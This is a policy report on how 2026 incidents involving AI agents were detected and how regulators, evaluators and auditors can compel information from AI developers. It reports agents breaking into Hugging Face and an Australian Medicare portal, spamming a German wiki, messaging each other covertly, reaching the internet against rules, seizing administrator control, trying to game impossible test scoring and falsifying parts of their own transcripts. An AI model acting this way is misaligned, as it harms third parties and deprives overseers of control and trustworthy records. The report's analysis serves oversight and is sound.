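OpenAI discovered its models' involvement in the attack on Hugging Face while investigating a separate alert. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the alert came on 19 July and concerned agent activity inside its own network that had not contributed to the attack. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. Hugging Face might have made the connection by itself, since its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its models'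 involvement on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

Some OpenAI staff had seen trouble much earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a security test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and made fixes. It resumed its security tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

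Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some could have triggered an earlier response, and says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance in early July. So staff had detected the failure, but it had not surfaced, because the people who could have acted on it did not have all the information.

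An auditor at OpenAI in late June might have found this weakness by reading the alert log and asking why the test was still running, without any better detection software. But the auditor would have needed access to incident records and the luck to be there at the right time.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but an alert helps only if the person who receives it understands it and stops the activity. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and staff let the test continue.

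### A moderator, two researchers and Reuters

The moderator of the German wiki had no reason to suspect that a major AI developer was involved. According to a timeline by the blogger Willison, agents began posting there on 24 May, and the moderator cleaned up the posts as spam on 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. They stopped on 22 June but returned briefly in early July.

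Sydney Von Arx of the nonprofit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher, found the edits to a German wiki in late August while searching for signs of unauthorised agents, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. About half of the usernames appeared to refer to OpenAI. Reuters reported their findings, and OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that the agents were its own, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026).

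Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had already known about the activity for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which does not address the claim about executives. The Nightingale researchers suspect that OpenAI knew as early as June, because visitors with links to the company came to the wiki shortly before the activity stopped. If so, OpenAI knew more than ten weeks before it said anything in public.

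OpenAI's explanation is that it had put the two incidents in different categories. According to a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and disclosed it the day after learning of its role. It considered the wiki incident an instance of misalignment, similar to examples it had already published. That classification could arguably be disputed, since a moderator had to delete the agents' pages.

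After Reuters published the story, other people started looking for more cases. Fortune (2026) soon reported 12 more affected websites, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding new ones. Volunteers could find these sites because the agents had left traces on public pages. They had no way to search OpenAI's private records, where the company had logged the Medicare incident a few weeks earlier.

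### The portal that nobody saw being hacked

The Medicare case is the best example of a developer finding a failure that everyone else had missed. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine *Information Age*, reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

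OpenAI then waited until 10 September to tell Australia, by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. Government security staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it had spent the time since August "validating and investigating the facts".

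The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI knew about it for at least 43 of those days. It told the Australian government after 29 days, and the government told the public 14 days later. Better detection would not have shortened this part of the delay. But the time before OpenAI knew was also long, and the government's own systems had not detected the breach. An official investigation will examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

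### What evaluators caught in their own tests

The UK AI Security Institute was much quicker. Its test began on 25 July, and its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. The institute contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI's (2026) account of incidents at two testing partners. OpenAI learned of the incident on 3 August and published its account the next day.

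The institute identified 19 events in which models acted outside the test's limits. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access but had not told them exactly how they could use it, which it considers a possible contributing cause.

Irregular's test was supposed to have no internet access, but someone had configured it wrongly. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked that website. Irregular told OpenAI about the attack on 29 July, and also reported related incidents with other developers' models in the same testing environment.

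The two evaluators found these incidents in environments they ran themselves, where they controlled the records and the monitoring. Monitoring a test closely can therefore reveal failures, but the incidents are weak evidence that an evaluator would find a failure inside a developer's own systems. They also involved mistakes or unclear instructions from the evaluators, so a developer has reason to check its evaluators too.

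They also show that OpenAI is not the only developer whose models have behaved this way. OpenAI appears so often in the table partly because the company, the victims and journalists have published so much about its incidents.

### What the invited investigators added

OpenAI had already said publicly that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face attack when it invited outsiders to investigate. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, therefore started out knowing about the failure, its victim and its approximate dates. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out to explain what the agents had done and why.

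The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would be scored, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The falsifications were all small, but they matter to future auditors, who rely on such transcripts as evidence.

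The investigators also improved the evidence. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and increased the total to about 1,300. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board.

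An auditor who can't search a company's systems can copy this check. But the messages also came from OpenAI, so the check could not reveal activity missing from both sets of data.

The three investigators had far too much material to read in six days, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying to them but could not rule out that it had.

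OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a broad description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The investigators say that, apart from redactions they noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

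According to The Decoder, METR had said that a thorough investigation would need the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators got a large set of transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using. Their scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

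The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation were also out of scope. These limits drew much of the criticism. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that he was troubled by reports that the company had restricted independent auditing. The critics make a persuasive case that the public did not get an independent judgement of OpenAI's conduct. Their criticism weakens the findings about the agents less, because those findings rest on a large body of evidence and a check for missing transcripts.

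The most serious exclusion was whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, before the investigators' final visit began on 15 August, but none of their seven agreed questions required the company to mention it. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, and the investigators published this in a footnote. It was a good lead to other incidents, but following it was not part of their job. Reuters published the story of the wiki within two weeks of their report.

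Finding an unknown failure is much harder for an auditor than explaining a known one, because nobody has told them which of several billion runs to read. The Hugging Face investigation shows that invited experts can explain a failure well in a short time, but it gives little evidence of whether they would have found it first.

### Why these cases give no detection rate

The table can't reliably show what share of failures each kind of observer finds, because it leaves out any failure that everyone missed or nobody made public, and the list kept growing as people searched. Besides the 12 extra websites, ITPro reports that OpenAI disclosed six more cases of misbehaviour by its agents in September.

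There is no natural way to count even the known incidents. Evaluators were first to notice two of the five incidents in the table, or 40%. If the 12 extra websites count as separate incidents, their share falls to 12%. If each of the 19 events at the UK institute counts separately instead, it rises to 87%. These figures are all arithmetically correct, but they would support opposite conclusions about evaluators.

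These groups also had unequal opportunities to find failures. Hugging Face could see only attacks on itself, volunteers only public websites, and METR's assessment ended before the earliest of these events. An auditor who had no chance to see a failure did not miss it in the way the Joint Commission's surveyors missed an unlit fire exit.

The overlap between two searches gave an estimate for the hospital accreditor, and the same method could give a partial one for OpenAI's own review. OpenAI could let an outsider check how many of the 12 websites were already in its internal records before Fortune's report. If nine were, the review had probably caught about three-quarters of incidents of that kind. As with the hospitals, the true share could be lower, and the check would not cover incidents that left no public trace.

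## What can authorities compel from AI developers, and what has that produced?

OpenAI can refuse to let an outsider compare its private incident records with the websites that volunteers found. It is harder to refuse the European Commission, which can fine a developer under the EU's AI Act for not answering its questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and which had happened in Europe.

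The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The developers' duties took effect a year earlier. The Commission explains that developers must tell it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" from those models. Fortune (2026) reports that these risks include cyber offence and loss of control, which fairly describe what happened at Hugging Face.

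In July, the EU postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, until December 2027 or later. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models still began in August.

### Documents first, then the model

The Act's main powers are in Articles 91 (information), 92 (evaluations), 93 (corrective measures) and 101 (fines).

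| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand the documents that the Act requires, and any other information it needs to check compliance | It must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access that can include source code | The information under Article 91 is insufficient, or the aim is to investigate a systemic risk |
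| 93 | Tell a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | An order to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently |

A developer that withholds information or access faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's other rules, so staying silent about a breach doesn't lower the maximum. For any developer with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum is 3% of turnover. A company's lawyers can respond on its behalf, but the company remains responsible if their answer is incomplete or misleading.

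To check compliance, the European Commission has to ask the developer for information before it can evaluate a model. PwC and the Joint Commission also began with the audited organization's own account, and both missed a lot. But the European Commission can evaluate a model without asking first to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports the AI Office.

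The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets detailed rules for these evaluations. Evaluators can be given all the access that the developer's own employees have, including to source code, model weights and the servers that run the model. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. METR's staff at Anthropic also have access close to an employee's, but Anthropic decided what to exclude, such as the design of its models.

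The Commission can choose outside experts to send, and the developer can object only to their independence or expertise. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with that developer, or any other, over at least the previous 12 months. Gujarat's factories showed why such ties matter. The regulation does not ban experts who have had these contracts, but applying the rule strictly could exclude many of the people who know most about testing advanced models, because they learned it by working with developers.

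In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can also overrule a developer's redactions. It can make the developer justify each claim of confidentiality and briefly describe what it has removed. If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it can disclose the information after giving the developer a week to object. But the regulation does not require the Commission to publish an evaluation. The public could therefore learn less from an evaluation with complete access than it did from METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic.

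Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions entering offices or questioning staff. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office can do both under Article 75a, which covers AI systems that the office alone supervises. These include products that a company builds on its own model, which would seem to include ChatGPT, but they may not include an unreleased model in a security test. That gap would matter in a case like Hugging Face, where on-call staff let a test continue after the alert of 27 June and could have told an inspector things that no policy document contained.

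If the danger is urgent, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, on first evidence of a breach. A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Several of the serious incidents of 2026 began in tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers argue the Act exempts research and therefore puts testing beyond the Commission's reach. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

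Both sides have a reasonable case. A research exemption would mean little if the Commission could investigate any experiment that went badly. But Hugging Face was a real company outside OpenAI's experiment, and the agents damaged its security. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, also told journalists that developers must always report such incidents to the Commission, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so.

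California's SB 53 makes a narrower exception for tests. A developer does not have to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls if this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. The developer must still report the law's other kinds of critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, even if they began in a test.

### From voluntary papers to formal demands

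The Commission first heard about the summer's attacks without having to demand the information. Euronext quotes an EU official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic each told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew. At that point the Commission could not fine them for not reporting the incidents.

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), a lawyer who represents developers describes the AI Office's earlier approach as "very cooperative". Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin's outlet had not independently verified this. If the report is right, the Commission turned to compulsion after the companies had voluntarily shared some documents but not enough.

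Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that must be too late, because Borak had already reported on them on the 26th (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Virkkunen confirmed to Euractiv that the requests were the first use of the new powers, but did not name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

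One set of requests concerned safety and security. The Commission asked about measures to stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model and about how developers monitor models after release. It also asked what access developers give to outside evaluators and what they do about the evaluators' recommendations, according to Nemko Digital, a compliance company.

The questions about evaluators are particularly useful. Virkkunen says the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, and an authority is now asking whether those experts could do their job and whether anyone listened to them. In New York, nobody checked this properly for hiring software until the State Comptroller reviewed the city's work.

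The other set of requests concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies. Mondaq reports that these companies had not published the required summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission could send legal demands to companies that had stayed out of the talks, whereas the ICO could do little in 2011 about companies that declined an audit. Because the Commission chose these companies for their apparent failure to comply, its findings will be weak evidence about the average developer.

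### Was a "simple request" compulsory?

The August requests were titled "Simple request for information", so the companies may not have had to reply. According to Mondaq, the Act's rules for AI systems let a company decline to answer a "simple" request, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply. If the August requests worked this way, they were closer to a cooperative audit than a compulsory one.

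But Article 91, which covers general-purpose models, does not divide requests into simple and formal ones. Under it, the developer "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. Mondaq also treats these requests as legally binding. The title therefore probably did not make them optional, although nobody seems to have tested this by refusing. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* quotes Virkkunen as saying that every company the Commission had asked about safety had replied.

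### What the Commission has learned so far

By 9 November, 11 weeks after the requests, all the replies had arrived and the AI Office was still analysing them. Virkkunen told journalists what the Commission had asked but did not describe any failure revealed in the answers. The public has therefore learned what worries the Commission but almost nothing new about how any developer protects or monitors its models.

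A Commission spokesperson gave a few details about incidents in September. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German outlet Heise, says that OpenAI's models had used websites and ways of communicating that internal rules prohibited. The agents had reportedly also used RubyGems, a platform for software developers, to communicate before the attack on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the Commission got this information from the companies' answers, their incident reports or the press.

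Developers had reported incidents, but Virkkunen said the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

The November questions were meant to fill these gaps. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

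The Commission sent these questions 108 days after OpenAI announced its models' part in the Hugging Face attack. The August requests, as Virkkunen described them, were about safety practices and did not ask for a list of incidents. An authority with legal powers can make a company answer its questions, but it can still miss incidents it doesn't ask about. METR's and Redwood's investigators at OpenAI had the same problem in August, when none of their agreed questions covered the Medicare breach.

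The companies' ignorance is harder to overcome, because a developer can't report an incident it never noticed, whatever the penalty for silence. But a fine for negligently incorrect answers gives it a reason to search its records before replying. OpenAI found the Medicare breach among billions of runs through such a search, but it finished documenting the breach before the August requests went out, so those requests didn't lead to the discovery. The November questions could show whether a company finds more incidents when it is legally required to count them.

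### American subpoenas and Australian emails

California can also compel developers to provide information, but what its subpoenas to OpenAI have produced is in dispute. The state says OpenAI responded with little more than blog posts and other public material. If so, the subpoenas revealed very little about the company's safeguards. A judge may now have to decide what OpenAI must hand over, which could produce more evidence than the subpoenas did but will take time.

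The public has at least learned something from the state's account about how the company responds to a demand. The Commission has published neither the answers it received nor a judgement of their quality, so Europeans don't know whether it got thousands of useful pages or a collection of blog posts.

In Australia, emails and text messages tabled in parliament helped explain the slow response to the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had already admitted, but they did not uncover another breach. The messages came from the government, not OpenAI, so they could not show what OpenAI had discussed internally before it told the government about the breach.

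Other American measures are either too new to have results or not compulsory. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028 but does not let state inspectors examine models themselves. If developers choose and pay the auditors, those auditors will face the same incentives that led auditors in Gujarat to pass polluting factories.

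The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 gives no authority a legal right to enter a developer's offices or see its records, and a developer that abandoned it would face embarrassment but no fine. But the accord contributed to OpenAI's decision to let in four assessors, so it may produce findings sooner than the state laws do.

### Forty people and an unfinished laboratory

The Commission cannot yet make full use of its powers. Shortly before they took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff were working on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. If those 40 had to examine the 30 or so companies that received requests in August, there would be little more than one person for each, though other staff may handle the copyright questions that most of those companies received. By comparison, METR has six people inside Anthropic alone. The Commission has since set up a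 new enforcement team and appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing models.

According to etailment, in September the Commission was also still building its own secure testing environments and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. The Commission can demand a model's weights, but a copy on a badly protected government server could be more dangerous than the failure it was looking for. Until it has somewhere safe to store the weights, it may have to test models on the developers' own computers. The regulation forbids developers from imposing technical limits that would seriously hamper an evaluation, though evaluators would need enough skill to notice such a limit.

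Uuk describes an open letter in which several organisations and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results for itself. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market. Their first demand seems more urgent, because fines won't deter misleading answers that the Commission can't detect.

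Tips could partly make up for the staff shortage. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build products on other companies' models. These businesses have a legal right to complain about a developer. The whistleblower tool may matter more for hidden failures, because employees like those who told Reuters they had known about the German wiki could safely direct the AI Office to records it would not otherwise know to request.

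The Commission has shown that it will penalise large American technology companies. In July, it fined Google a total of €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. It may be years before we know whether it will also fine an AI developer. The Commission normally has five years from a breach to impose a fine, but each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. For a breach in August 2026, it could impose a fine as late as August 2036, or later if a court case suspends the deadline.

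## How can cooperation and compulsion be combined?

The European Commission can fine a developer for withholding documents, but it has few staff to examine them. METR has people working inside Anthropic, but they have no legal right to be there. Regulators in other industries have tried to combine inside access with legal power, usually by asking firms to cooperate while keeping the option to penalize them.

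### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described this approach as an enforcement pyramid in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator does most of its work at the base, advising and persuading firms. If a firm doesn't respond, the regulator moves up to warnings, then fines, then prosecution. At the top, it suspends or revokes the firm's licence. Once the firm cooperates, the regulator moves back down.

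Persuasion works better when the firm believes the regulator might escalate to its most severe penalty. Suppose a safeguard costs $4 million to repair. If the worst the firm can expect is a $2 million fine, ignoring the regulator is cheaper. If the worst outcome is a suspension that would cost $50 million, the repair is the better choice once the firm puts the chance of suspension above 8%, and it may make the repair after the regulator's first letter.

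The company also has to believe that the regulator would use its strongest penalty. A regulator whose only penalty is closing a company down will rarely dare to use it, and the company knows this. Having smaller penalties to impose first makes the threat of closure more believable.

Climbing the pyramid takes time, which is a serious objection where a single failure could be grave. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over three days, and the Commission sent its first formal requests to developers six weeks later. A regulator can start higher up when the danger is great, as the EU's interim measures allow, but only if it knows about the danger.

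A regulator also needs to know whether a firm is really cooperating. The police and justice agencies that the ICO audited accepted almost all of its recommendations but left many of the urgent ones unfinished. A regulator that looked only at whether they accepted the recommendations would have seen no reason to escalate.

### What Wells Fargo's examiners knew

Anthropic compares METR's position to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

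Bank examiners have much more power than METR. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States, and the law lets its examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question the bank's officers under oath. A bank can't refuse an examination, but Anthropic keeps some material from METR and could legally end the arrangement. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs adds that large banks get teams of examiners, while METR has six people at Anthropic. METR's advantage is that it can publish its findings, whereas bank examiners' reports are confidential.

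Even so, the OCC's examiners failed to stop the Wells Fargo scandal. The bank's sales practices led to as many as two million phony customer accounts, and it paid a $185 million fine in September 2016, according to Fox Business' *Bank Regulator Rips Its Own Supervision of Wells Fargo Sales Practices*.

The OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017), written by an office within the agency, reports that by January 2010 examiners had heard of 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming the bank's sales incentives. The examiners asked a senior executive, Carrie Tolstedt, about them. She replied that the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints and that the bank investigated them. The reviewers found no evidence that the examiners then demanded an analysis or looked for the cause themselves.

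The examiners also received the same internal reports as the bank's board. These reports showed that sales violations were the most common subject of complaints to the bank's ethics line. The examiners planned to test the incentive scheme in the 2011 and 2013 fiscal years but never did. In 2011, they replaced a 66-day review of pay with a 20-day review of how the bank's own auditors covered pay.

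In 2013, they gave the incentive scheme only a "high level" review and noted that they had too few staff to assess the bank's consumer protection programme fully. In January 2014, they told the bank that they had found nothing in the scheme that would encourage aggressive selling. By then, the Los Angeles Times had published two articles on the bank's sales practices.

The OCC was no better at following up. In March 2010, it told Wells Fargo to set up a bank-wide system for managing complaints. It closed that demand in October 2013, although the bank had not fully met it, and the problem was still uncorrected in April 2017. The reviewers also found no records for eight of 14 whistleblower cases that had reached the examiners since 2012.

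The OCC did escalate, more than six years after the examiners' meeting with Tolstedt. Curry (2016), then the head of the agency, told the Senate that it had ordered Wells Fargo to improve its controls, reimburse customers and pay a $35 million penalty.

The OCC was reviewing its own work here, but it was hard on itself, and the Treasury's independent inspector general also found that it had missed chances to act (*Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities*, 2021). Still, this one notorious case can't show how often resident examiners fail, because the public rarely hears about it when they stop a bad practice early.

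The examiners had the complaint figures and could have demanded more, so lack of access doesn't explain what happened. They accepted a manager's explanation without testing it. METR's staff at Anthropic could make the same mistake, but if they find a problem, they can tell the public without waiting for a superior to act.

### The same banks under two supervisors

Stronger evidence about regulators' willingness to be tough comes from state-chartered banks, about 80% of American commercial banks. Under a 1994 law, state and federal examiners take turns at the same banks, switching every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses this rotation to compare the two groups of examiners. Because the law fixes the schedule in advance, federal examiners are no more likely than state ones to arrive when a bank is in trouble.

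Federal and state examiners rate banks on the same scale, covering capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market risk. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. The gap was largest for management, where examiners have the most room for judgement. Some banks also seem to have tidied their books before a federal examination, so the true gap may be larger.

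Agarwal and colleagues found that a bank was more likely to fail later if its state examiners had been especially lenient compared with the federal ones. States with more lenient regulators also had higher rates of bank failure. These findings suggest that the harsher federal ratings were more accurate, though harsher ratings are not necessarily so.

State regulators disputed the results. According to *Sumit Agarwal*, an article about an earlier version of the study, they objected to some of the data and to two of the four researchers working for the Federal Reserve system, which supplies some of the federal examiners.

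Both sets of examiners had compulsory powers, so consent can't explain the difference. State regulators were more lenient when local unemployment was high and when they lacked money and skilled staff. The study found no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. A government that depends on a few AI developers for growth or military strength would have a similar reason to avoid harsh findings, even if its legal powers were strong.

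The rotation also made supervision more lenient than it had been when state and federal regulators both oversaw a bank at all times. An authority that alternates yearly between a strict auditor and a lenient one may therefore lose some of the benefit of the strict one.

### Skilled person reports

British financial regulators can compel an audit without carrying it out themselves. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, they can require a firm to provide a report by a "skilled person", often an accounting, law or consulting firm. The regulator nominates or approves the skilled person, or appoints one directly. The audited firm pays either way, and the report goes to the regulator.

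Anthropic chose Accenture and will fund its work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Under a rule like section 166, Anthropic might still propose Accenture and would still pay, but a regulator could reject Accenture because of its other business with Anthropic. The regulator would also receive the report.

A skilled person may still go easy on a firm that could become a client. Researchers in Gujarat reduced that temptation by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central pool. However, a skilled person also needs the regulator's approval for the next job, which PwC did not need when it assessed Facebook.

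### Assurance levels for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for AI audits, on the premise that audits differ in how much dishonesty they can withstand. The costs are their rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with queries to one system and selected documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in documents | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
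| 2, moderate | Months, with logs, incident records and staff interviews | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and undisclosed major training runs | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
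| 4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and, as a near-term goal, level 2 for the most advanced. In January 2026, they thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if investment began soon. METR's access at Anthropic falls short of level 3 because Anthropic keeps its models' design off limits.

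Their second premise is that private auditors can keep up with the industry better than governments can, provided someone checks the auditors. They propose a non-profit body, with government-approved standards, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

The third premise is that companies will have reasons to take part. Customers and insurers might insist on audits, and governments could refuse to buy from unaudited developers. Brundage and colleagues admit these incentives may not be enough, since some developers don't sell to governments and others may profit from cutting corners, so they also consider making audits compulsory.

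### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that a government set the outcomes it wants, license private regulators to achieve them, and require every AI developer to hire one. They argue that legislatures can't write technical rules fast enough, and that industry bodies shouldn't decide how much risk the public bears. A private regulator could monitor its clients and penalise violations, and competition between regulators would encourage better methods. Clark works for Anthropic, which would have to hire one of these regulators.

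The government has to be able to tell whether a private regulator is doing its job. Officials can count frequent harms, such as fraudulent payments, but rare disasters make this much harder. If a private regulator were so careless that its clients had a 5% chance of a grave failure each year, it would still have about a 60% chance of going ten years without one. The government would therefore have to inspect the regulator's methods, which requires some of the expertise it was relying on the regulator to provide.

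Fathom, a non-profit, has a similar plan for "independent verification organisations", described in Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. The government would again set outcomes and license the verifiers, but developers could choose whether to take part. Those that did would need certification and receive partial protection from lawsuits. The verifiers could not impose penalties of their own.

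That protection could attract developers that would otherwise refuse an audit. But Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers broad protection from liability in return for a shallow audit would make almost everyone worse off.

Scholl, a policy analyst, thinks competition would ruin both plans. An auditor that goes beyond the legal minimum is slower and more expensive than its competitors, so developers will hire someone else. He compares the verifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Those agencies gave top ratings to bad packages of loans because the banks paying them could otherwise go to a more compliant agency. The government had certified the agencies too, but any penalty was years away and too small to threaten them.

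Regulators could assign auditors at random, but Scholl objects that this would remove the competition for clients that is supposed to produce better methods. Accuracy bonuses like those in the Gujarat trial might restore some of that competition, if someone could recheck the auditors' work.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the law require frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Scholl's objection also applies to this proposal if developers can choose the evaluator.

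### If a developer ends the audit halfway

Suppose an auditor is six weeks into a three-month audit and asks for incident logs that seem to be missing, and the developer then ends the contract. The table shows who would find out under each arrangement and what they could do. The AI proposals aren't in force, so their rows apply the proposals' general rules to this case.

| Arrangement | Who learns of it | What they can do |
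|---|---|---|
| METR inside Anthropic | The public, if METR announces it | Criticise Anthropic |
| Assurance levels 1 and 2 | The board and, in some cases, a regulator | Treat the refusal as a bad sign |
| Assurance level 3 | An oversight body as well | Examine the auditor's unredacted report |
| Licensed private regulator | The private regulator, and the government if someone tells it | Penalise the developer if it hires no replacement |
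| Fathom's verification organisation | The verifier | Withhold certification, and with it the protection from lawsuits |
| Skilled person report | The financial regulator that required it | Enforce the requirement or appoint someone else |
| Resident bank examiner | The bank regulator | Order the bank to comply |

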